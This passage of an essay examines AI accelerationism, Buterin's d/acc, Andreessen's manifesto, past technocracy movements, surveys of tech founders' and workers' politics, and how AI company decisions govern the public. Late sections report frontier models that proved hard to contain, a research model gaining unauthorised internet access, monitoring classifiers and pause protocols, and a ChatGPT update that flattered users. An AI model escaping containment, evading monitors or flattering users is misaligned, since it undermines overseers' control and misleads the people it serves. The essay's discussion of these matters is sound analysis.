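The numbers are invented, and an accelerationist could fairly ask for different ones. If an accident drove away enough customers to make a company lose more than 500, testing would pay and competition would make AI safer. Car makers do advertise their crash-test results, though governments or insurers often run the tests. Companies can also earn money by finding each other's faults.

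*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety. O'Neill and colleagues want rich countries to give up economic growth as a goal, and they find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology. But their proposals include caps on resource use. Someone would have to set those caps, and it would be fair to ask, as Hayek did of central planners, where they would get the information to do so.

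Communities may struggle to deal with harmful projects without a regulator. Buterin advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which many small donations determine how a larger fund supports public projects. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other users thought harmful, so he proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding. He reported that "lots of people hated it" and concluded that decentralised groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones.

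The accelerationists' best reply on races is that a government that slows its own companies does not slow those in other countries. Buterin agrees that whoever cheats most on a slowdown will tend to get ahead, but he doesn't think winning the race is a solution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits on its computing. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and would prefer limits that apply to everyone equally.

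### Does variety make AI safer?

Markets improve through failure. When a bad restaurant closes, a better one opens, and the neighbourhood survives. Buterin thinks technology often improves this way too, with one version causing a problem and the next fixing it, although he insists that the fix takes deliberate effort. Air pollution fell after the London smog of 1952 because people acted to reduce it, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, people had years of visible damage to react to. With AI, a failure may leave no chance to build a better version. O'Neill and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

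If one mistake can be irreversible, having more developers means more chances to make it. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With three developers, the total risk is about 3%. With twenty, it is about 18%, and each developer would have to cut its own risk from 1% to about 0.15% to bring the total back to 3%.

But variety does help against other dangers. If three separately built monitoring systems each miss one attack in ten, and their errors are independent, only one attack in a thousand will get past all three. If every hospital uses the same model, a single flaw can disable them all. And a would-be dictator would find it easier to seize one AI laboratory than twenty.

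The claim that many competing AIs are safer than a few regulated ones is true if good systems can stop a bad one before it does its damage, but not otherwise. Neither Hayek nor Fisher helps to decide this. It depends on whether AI makes attack or defence easier, and the answer may differ between, say, computer hacking and engineered viruses.

Accelerationists can also point out that control may be irreversible. Buterin takes this seriously because a worldwide AI regulator might reduce the risk of extinction but raise the risk of a permanent totalitarian state. Delay also harms people, and he thinks slow approval of vaccines and other medicines has caused many deaths. These are good reasons to be careful about which powers to give a regulator. But anyone who worries about permanent tyranny also has reason to worry about an AI accident that can't be undone.

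### How many competitors would there be?

The market argument also assumes that a free market will keep producing many AIs. In June 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* (roughly, "Accelerating AI may be capitalism's perfect detonation point"), a speech by Lu Zhoulai, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute. Lu (2026) observed that railways and electricity took decades to spread, which gave societies time to adjust their institutions. Control over the leading AI models, computing power and data passed to a few companies on the American west coast within a few years. According to the article, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, China about 25%, and everybody else about 5%.

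Lu argues for the Chinese system, and the article's other figures fit less well with his account of American monopoly. By February 2026 Chinese models had led the world in usage for several weeks, and China supplied more than half of the world market in exported tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure AI output. China was apparently winning many of the customers with about a third of America's computing power. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, which makes it hard for an American company to lock customers in.

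Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's V3 are the best evidence that competition can survive. But anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and Lu stresses that most businesses must rent their computing from the same few large companies. Open weights also make mistakes harder to correct, since a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

O'Neill and colleagues report two trends with opposite effects on competition. The computing power used to train the most advanced models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, a four- to fivefold increase each year that very few companies can match. Yet the smallest model that can manage a given difficult task is halving in size every three months, so after a year it is about a sixteenth as large. If both trends continue, only a handful of companies will have this year's best AI, but almost anyone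 will be able to use last year's. That is healthy competition for most customers, but it is much less reassuring to people who fear what the most powerful system might do.

Buterin doubts that a balance among many powerful AIs would last, and cites Ethereum's experience as evidence. Its users worried that too much of the network relied on a single program, Prysm, and they reduced its share from over 70% to under 45%, but only through constant persuasion. Buterin calls this the old libertarian dream of preventing monopoly through social pressure instead of government, and says it was not an "automatic market process". He expects a balance among AIs to be harder to keep, because a system that can improve itself may outpace its rivals, and once AIs are stronger than people, nobody will be able to restore the balance.

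### Buterin's amendment

*My techno-optimism* came out in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, and Fortune (2023) described it as a response. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their fear of central power. But he does not think profit alone will pick the right technologies, and he proposes speeding up some of them first. He calls this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He recommends it to accelerationists as a more selective kind of e/acc, and to effective altruists as a new name for their old idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

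Buterin's central claim is that freedom depends on defence being easy. Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people live with constant danger or accept a strong protector, who may never leave. Technology can also make defence easier. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to spy on everyone in search of hackers. If buildings filter viruses out of the air and laboratories can design vaccines within weeks, lockdowns are less necessary. Buterin would also encourage cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are, and tools such as Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on X when users who normally disagree both find them helpful.

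Several competing AIs are safer than one if defence is easy. The market argument leaves open whether it is, so Buterin wants people to make it easy. Markets alone probably won't do enough of this, because defences such as air filters also protect people who didn't pay for them. He has put money into such projects through a fund that requires them to be open source, and he has spent years working on new ways to pay for public goods.

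An accelerationist could object that choosing the right technologies requires the foresight that the *Notes* say nobody has. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Buterin admits that the categories blur, but says the same is true of "freedom" and "equality", which people still find useful. His approach also doesn't need one authority to choose, since different funders and engineers can back different technologies. The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the harder problem that if d/acc relies on engineers' good intentions and their friends' approval, it has to survive as a culture for generations, and financial incentives can weaken a culture.

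By January 2025 Buterin thought the most compelling criticism came from people who expected AGI within about three years. Defenses such as better air filters would not arrive in time, so he considered how to slow down dangerous technology. His first choice was legal liability for harm, which does not require officials to predict how AI will develop. He would apply it to users, to companies that offer AI as a service and perhaps to developers. He also suggested holding owners liable for equipment that a rogue AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. In the example of the two companies, either would run the tests if it had to pay the full 10,000. But a company worth only 400 would still do better to skip them, because it cannot lose more than 400. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, and Buterin conceded that it would not restrain armies, which he considered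 the most likely to cause them.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could secretly exempt a military. This cleverly addresses the founders' worry about corruption at the top, because one honest body could stop a dangerous project that the other two wanted to continue. However, one corrupt body could also switch off most of the world's AI. Buterin regards both liability and the chip controls as temporary, because AI that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

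Buterin and Verdon debated on 25 March 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether AI should slow down, and how open-source software and hardware might spread power more widely. Verdon had earlier debated Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos - Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's notes, describes Verdon as evasive but reports that he eventually agreed a ban might be right for some technologies. If so, he and Buterin disagree less about whether governments may ever restrict a technology than about how dangerous AI is. Verdon sees almost no danger, but Buterin thinks the risk is worth worrying about, citing a survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to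 10% on average.

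## How accelerationists portray engineers, and what engineers believe

If governments leave AI alone, the people who build it will decide much of what it becomes. Effective accelerationists are content with that, partly because they admire engineers. The idea that engineers should lead society is much older than effective accelerationism. About a century ago, an American economist wanted engineers to take over the country's industry, and during the Depression a short-lived movement wanted them to run all of North America.

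### Veblen and the technocrats

The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in magazine essays in 1919, collected as *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), that modern industry had become one enormous machine that only engineers understood. But financiers and absentee owners controlled it, and they made their money by limiting output to keep prices up. Veblen called this sabotage, which he defined, in a phrase he took from radical trade unionists, as a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". He thought engineers could end it by going on strike, since industry could not run without them. A "soviet of technicians" would then abolish absentee ownership and plan production and transport for everyone's benefit.

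No such strike took place, and Veblen hardly expected one. He ended the book by assuring the owners that they had nothing to worry about "just yet". He thought engineers "a harmless and docile sort, well fed on the whole", and loyal to the firms that paid them. They would also have needed the support of miners and railway workers, but nobody organised it. Some engineers were rebellious, but reformers such as Morris Cooke mostly had the narrower aim of reducing the electricity companies' influence over their professional society.

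Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York, tried again in 1932. Working with engineers at Columbia University, he announced that machines had made the price system obsolete and proposed to replace money with energy certificates. Engineers would calculate the energy needed to make everything the continent produced, and every adult would receive an equal share of certificates to spend. Nobody could save them or give them away, so nobody could grow rich or fall into debt. Experts would run each industry and choose their own successors, and there would be no politicians. Scott called this system technocracy, and his followers expected it to cut the working week to about sixteen hours.

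Newspapers across the country covered the idea that winter. Then reporters discovered that Scott had exaggerated his engineering career, Columbia disowned the project, and a rambling radio speech he gave in January 1933 put off many who were still interested. Scott carried on with Technocracy Incorporated, an organisation whose members wore matching grey suits. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal gave people a less drastic remedy for the Depression, but the historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), put more weight on the technocrats' failure to work out how to get power. They despised parties and elections, so they had to wait for the economy to collapse completely, but it recovered instead.

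The plan would probably have failed even if its supporters had held political power, for the reasons Hayek gave. An hour of surgery and an hour of weeding both use little energy, so prices set in energy would not reflect how scarce surgeons are. Verdon measures civilisation by the energy it captures, which is surprisingly close to Scott's measure, given that Scott wanted to abolish markets and Verdon wants to free them.

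### The engineer as hero

Verdon has described e/acc as a cure for low morale. According to Roose, who relied on a listener's transcript, he said in a 2023 Twitter Space that friends who worked on powerful technologies got depressed "because the whole system tells them that they are bad". The New Atlantis quotes him blaming a "pervasive mind virus" in large technology companies for making engineers hate themselves. His remedy was to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

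This is a much smaller demand than Veblen's. Verdon wanted engineers to be proud of their work and do more of it, but he didn't propose putting them in charge of anything. On the podcast *Moment of Zen*, he said e/acc helped builders express how they felt about their role in society and be happier day to day.

Most engineers would not qualify as heroes, though. The New Atlantis describes e/acc as a test of whether someone is a builder or a "wagie", a person who mindlessly collects a salary from a big technology company. Verdon complained on Twitter that such companies select for "pure status-seekers rather than builders". He had left one after three years, sold his car and moved back in with his parents. He took out a loan to start a company and filled his home with $100,000 worth of graphics chips.

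That story is about an engineer who became a founder, and it leaves out the salaried people who designed the chips. It also repeats Veblen's complaint that engineers are too comfortable to revolt. But Veblen wanted them to revolt against investors, whereas e/acc wants them to leave their jobs and find investors.

### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), gives the fullest portrait of the technologist as hero. It uses the words "We believe" more than a hundred times and lists writers to read "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Andreessen's firm has not disowned the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted the podcast episode in which he discussed it with his co-founder, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

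Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he thinks only technology can keep growth going forever. He concludes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". He wants the rich world to use a thousand times as much energy as it does now, everyone else to catch up, and the population to reach 50 billion or more, eventually across several planets.

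Many economists would accept a version of this reasoning about growth, but it supports technology as a whole and doesn't show that any particular technology is worth having. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run better but poisoned children for decades. Andreessen makes no such distinctions when he discusses AI. He writes that slowing it down "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, any deaths caused by releasing an AI too hastily would also be a form of murder.

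Besides the argument for markets he takes from Hayek, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a new technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". This is a good reason to welcome inventors, but the estimate is an average over a whole economy, and a product whose inventor keeps little of its value can still do more harm than good.

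His other argument uses comparative advantage, David Ricardo's theory of why people trade even with someone who is worse than they are at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because an hour in court earns her more than an hour of typing. Andreessen believes this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Under Ricardo's theory, people would still have something to sell even if AI were better at every task, but they might not earn enough to live on. If a computer can do a secretary's typing for less than the price of her lunch, she can keep the job only by working for less than that. Andreessen opposes the usual remedy, a basic income for everyone, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". But he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable.

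Andreessen portrays technologists as heroes in a section headed "Becoming Technological Supermen". He thinks advancing technology is one of the most virtuous things a person can do, and he recommends technical education, practical skills and working in teams. He describes technologists as being on a hero's journey, "conquering dragons, and bringing home the spoils for our community". "We are not victims," he writes, "we are conquerors." He also adapts a passage from what he describes only as "a manifesto of a different time and place" to call technology "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The passage comes from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909. Marinetti later helped to write the founding programme of Italian fascism, and Andreessen lists him among his patron saints.

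Andreessen's manifesto never mentions engineers, except in a criticism of "social engineering", and never uses the word "builder". The people Andreessen praises are entrepreneurs, technologists and industrialists. He says anyone with "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop" can join them, but he gives no special role to people who write code for a salary.

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He thinks a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" has attacked technology under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Several of these are jobs at technology companies. Risk managers protect payment systems from theft, and trust and safety teams remove child abuse images. Even Bayeslord, whom Andreessen lists as a patron saint of techno-optimism, had defended work on AI alignment.

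Andreessen's other enemies include stagnation, bureaucracy, monopolies, central planning and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should prove a technology safe before using it. Scott's technocrats would also belong on this list. Andreessen attacks the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" and describes the people who hold it as "unelected, and unaccountable" and insulated from the consequences of their mistakes. Founders of AI companies are also unelected. He would presumably reply that they answer to their customers, who can leave, but an AI company also affects people who aren't its customers.

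### How typical is the manifesto?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with statements by two organisations that disagree with him and with each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments stop its development. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute studies the harm that AI does to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev applied the same four groups of questions to all three texts: what future the writers imagine, who gains and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of science, and how far people can still change its course.

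The three texts portray technologists very differently. In Andreessen's, entrepreneurs and technologists are the main source of progress, and regulators and sceptics hinder it. Yudkowsky's institute complains that AI laboratories and researchers are not approaching the danger "in an effective and serious way". Gebru's institute wants researchers to choose and design projects with the communities they affect, pay those communities for their work, and be willing not to build something at all.

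Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three camps are determinists, because each describes a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt its own solution. This seems too strong, since a doctor who warns that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics isn't a determinist. Andreessen even ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that people have a duty to fight for a better one.

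The comparison's main limit is that it uses only one text for each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot. Different texts could have changed it a great deal. If they had chosen *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* for the accelerationists, that side of the comparison would have centered on thermodynamics instead of the entrepreneur.

Andreessen is not typical even of people who run or fund AI companies. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) identified 19 leading executives and investors and examined 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted it, then gave each text a "pro" and an "anti" score, counting the more forceful kinds of sentence double and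 adjusting for length. Adherence is the pro score minus the anti score, and balance is the smaller score divided by the total, so a text that scores 10 for and 5 against gets 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance. Balance ranges from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (perfectly even).

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided. Sam Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* was also strongly in favour, while a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei leaned heavily against it. Investors differed too, and a 2017 article by Vinod Khosla and a 2022 book chapter by Hemant Taneja were among the most balanced texts. The exact scores don't mean much, because they depend on the weights that Pérez-Urbina chose and on what busy executives are willing to publish. But the texts differ too much for the manifesto to be treated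 as representing the industry's leaders.

### What founders believe

Surveys are better evidence of what technologists think than manifestos are, because researchers choose whom to ask. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, took a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They registered their predictions in advance and put their questions to 4,245 people in the last week of February 2017. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and the researchers excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the remaining 603 were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised over $1 million from investors. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

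The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. On social questions they were as liberal as Democratic donors, with 96% in favour of same-sex marriage. 83% supported higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, and 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted trade unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

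One question made people choose between four combinations of these views:

| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires among the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Tax the wealthy but don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly but don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
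| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The last column represents only about 70 people, but founders were the only one of these groups in which most people wanted both to tax the rich and to leave business fairly free. Nearly four in five opposed tight regulation, as Andreessen does. But nearly four in five also wanted to tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes, which the manifesto does not advocate.

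Founders have a financial reason to dislike regulation, so Broockman and colleagues tested whether that fully explained their dislike. They asked half the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's practice and 96% of the florists'. Among the public, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' practice was unfair. Founders therefore seem to like market prices in general, including those that don't make them money.

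The founders were less hostile to rules for particular technologies than to government regulation in general. Broockman and colleagues asked whether regulation of drones, self-driving cars and internet data should increase, stay the same or decrease. On a scale from 0 (increase) to 1 (decrease), their published results imply an average of about 0.35 for founders and 0.25 for Democrats. An average below 0.5 means that more of the founders' answers favored increasing regulation than decreasing it.

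American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 essay sympathetic to the industry, uses this survey to argue that Silicon Valley was never really libertarian. Only 24% of founders wanted a government limited to defence and police, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans among the public. The essay omits the figure for Democratic donors, which was 5%. Its main point still holds, because the founders supported higher taxes, which libertarians do not usually favour. The essay's list of seven movements now active in technology circles, from effective altruism to the "New Right", does not include effective accelerationism.

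The survey is dated, since it sampled people listed in 2013. Founders whose companies had closed were also less likely to reply. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, published on Crooked Timber in November 2023, Malhotra suggested that the technology elite might be moving to the right on issues besides regulation, since many of its members had spoken out against Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. He called this a conjecture and said he had no survey evidence for it.

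### What employees believe

In an article in *The Sociological Review*, Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling studied the much larger group of people who work for these founders, comparing American technology workers with employees in every other sector of the economy, 18 sectors in all. In *Unique values among workers in tech*, an interview published by the Institute for Futures Studies, Selling said that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no workforce was more anti-establishment, meaning that they distrust established authority and show it by rejecting the mainstream media or criticising the two-party system. Their employer's announcement, *Why AI is so alert to racism*, was less careful, claiming that no sector's employees sympathised more with left-wing values and giving technology workers' disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020 as an example.

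Selling said this profile is typical of the profession, not of technology firms. If so, a programmer at a bank probably has more in common politically with a programmer at Google than with the bank's other staff. He could not say how technology workers come to hold these views, but suggested growing up online, going to university and high intelligence as possible reasons.

Bosses in technology are less conservative than bosses elsewhere, but their employees are so liberal that the political gap between the two groups was the fourth largest of the 18 sectors. Selling thinks this may help explain why technology firms have so many protests and whistleblowers. He also suggested in the announcement that ChatGPT is alert to racism and sexism because of its makers' values. That is possible, but a company afraid of bad publicity would train its chatbot the same way whatever its engineers thought.

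American technology workers may be unusual. *Let that sink in* examines technology workers' views on culture and economics and their trust in the establishment, using the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, two long-running surveys of the general public in many countries. Technology workers outside the United States were also culturally liberal, but did not share the Americans' economic views or their hostility to the establishment. So the experience of writing software does not by itself explain why American programmers like Sanders.

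The same study found that developers held more extreme views than both other professional elites and people in technology who do not write software. *The high-tech elite* (2026), which also uses the European Social Survey, finds that developers also differ from other elites in their personal values, while their non-developer colleagues resemble those elites. Surveys of "tech workers" that mix programmers with salespeople and managers may therefore describe neither group well.

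Robert Dorschel's book *The Social Codes of Tech Workers* (2025) examines which social class tech workers belong to. RealClearBooks' review, *The Revolution Will Not Be Digitized* (2026), points out that their pay and education ought to make them content with the status quo, and so conservative. But they also tend to be young, live in cities, and support trade unions and the Democrats. Strimling sees them as a new part of the middle class that uses its privileged position within capitalism to reform it. That description fits the American evidence better than the European.

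### Founders, investors and engineers

Founders and employees probably differ most on unions. Three-quarters of the founders wanted unions to be weaker, while the review of Dorschel's book describes technology workers as pro-union. Broockman and colleagues found signs of how this split develops when they surveyed students at Stanford, whose graduates start the most technology companies. Among computer science students, 57% wanted to tax the wealthy without regulating business tightly, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology students. The computer science students also shared the founders' views on Uber and the florists, but they agreed with other Democrats on unions. Many people apparently like markets before they enter the industry, and some come to dislike unions only once they have employees.

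No comparable survey covers investors. Their views are known mainly from what they publish and whom they fund, and investors who publish or fund others are likely to have the strongest opinions. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that the industry's big donors moved to the right while employees of Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly backed Democrats in 2024.

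None of these studies measures support for effective accelerationism. Broockman and colleagues did their survey five years before the movement existed, and the research on employees concerns general political values rather than how fast AI should advance. Those values could be consistent with either support for accelerationism or opposition to it. An engineer who distrusts authority might agree with Verdon about bureaucrats, or might distrust the billionaires who agree with him. Party loyalty isn't a reliable guide either. In 2023, Elon Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a year later he backed Donald Trump.

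## How decisions inside AI companies come to govern the public

Whatever technologists think about politics, some of them already make decisions that strangers have to live with. So does a baker who stops selling rye bread, but nobody would call the baker the government of the street. A de facto governor is someone whose decisions bind the public in practice although no law or election gave them that authority. The decisions have to pass three tests:

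1. They bind many people.
2. Those people cannot easily avoid them.
3. No public mandate stands behind them.

Decisions at a large AI company often fall somewhere between those of a baker and those of a tax office. A baker's decisions affect few people, and they can buy bread elsewhere. A tax office binds millions who can't avoid it, but elected legislators wrote the tax law and can change it. An AI company's customers can leave with some difficulty, and the law covers part of what the company does.

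### How design can work like law

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people can settle political questions by building things. His best-known example was the bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways, which were too low for buses. Winner, relying on a biography of Moses, wrote that the bridges kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, away from the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the law already kept buses off the parkways. Winner's general point survives even if Joerges is right. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on buses, but buses still can't use the parkways until someone rebuilds the bridges.

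The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig applied a similar idea to software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Lessig thought four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning how the physical or digital world is built. Online, the architecture is code. AOL, then a large American internet provider, limited its chat rooms to 23 people, and its software kept a 24th person from getting in. A law against bigger gatherings would have needed police and courts to enforce it, and people could have broken it and argued about it afterwards.

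AI developers have the kind of power Lessig described, but with less control over its effects. AOL's programmers knew exactly what their limit would do. A company that trains a model to follow written rules has to test the model to find out how well the training worked, and the model may still break a rule or apply one where nobody meant it to.

### Rules for how models behave

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes faithfulness as the foundation. Under this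 value, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That is probably true, but it makes the rules harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a model has broken a rule against long answers, but people can disagree about whether it has shown enough "care", and the people who train the model decide.

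Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which employees used to call the "soul" document, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The company released an updated version in January. Amanda Askell, who led the writing, is a philosopher by training and works on Anthropic's technical staff, so the rule-makers are not all engineers. *Claude's constitution* credits many contributors inside and outside the company. The constitution applies to the general-access models, and Anthropic says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

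Users never have to read either document. Developers can use such a text to produce example conversations and grade a model's answers, then train the model until it tends to give answers that score well. The commercial version of Claude has two further layers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy that forbids certain applications. In Lessig's terms, training and monitoring are architecture, and the usage policy is closer to law, because a customer can break it and face the consequences.

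These rules reach many people. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI withdrew it within days, but until then it altered the advice that hundreds of millions of people were getting, though none of them had asked for the change. That October, Sam Altman said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

Customers can sometimes reverse or avoid an AI company's decisions. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company soon restored it for paying users. People with the right hardware can also run an open-weight model and retrain it as they like. But a job applicant screened by an employer's chatbot didn't choose the model and may not know which one it is. The rules bind people in this position most firmly because they can't avoid them by cancelling a subscription.

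The rules have little public mandate. Both companies have asked members of the public for their views, but employees decide what to do with the answers. The new disclosure laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions and don't specify what values a model should have. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. That is a reason for a company to take this power, but it isn't evidence that anyone gave the company that power.

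### Releasing a model, or stopping work on one

AI companies also decide who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deployed its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company briefed senior officials at several government agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. This was a sensible way to let defenders find flaws before attackers did, but it also let Anthropic's staff choose whose software would be made safer first.

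Other models stay inside the companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An internal model can still write its successor's code, and it might escape.

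OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting, describes who decides on safeguards for its models. A group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and the company itself defines both "High" and "sufficiently".

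In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on the newest models it planned to deploy. It also put its largest frontier training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The 20% is the extra computing a new monitoring system needs for the work it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. Many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

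The new procedures gave some employees the power to stop training runs and tests, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The monitoring system is supposed to alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A run could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble, but staff don't have to prove that anything is wrong before they stop it.

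OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much less than an hour, but it doesn't include the time before someone gives the order.

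Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but people outside the company had little way to judge. Axios also reported that the frontier companies had all signed a letter about "pacing" their work, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

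Decisions about release and training pass the tests more clearly than rules for chatbots do. Someone who dislikes how ChatGPT responds can use a rival, but nobody can opt out of depending on hospitals and banks whose computers a badly contained model might attack. People can't opt out of the effects of delay either, as accelerationists point out. A two-week pause can't harm patients much, but keeping a model internal for years could.

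These decisions have some public mandate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, including those of the European Union's AI Act. The separate Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Legislators therefore have some say over the minimum OpenAI must do, but the company can change its mind about anything it does beyond that.

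### Who controls the companies

Executives can overrule their safety advisers, so it matters who can overrule the executives. At OpenAI in 2023, that power belonged to the board of the non-profit that controlled the business. The board's duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. When it dismissed Altman that November, the board said he had not been consistently candid with it.

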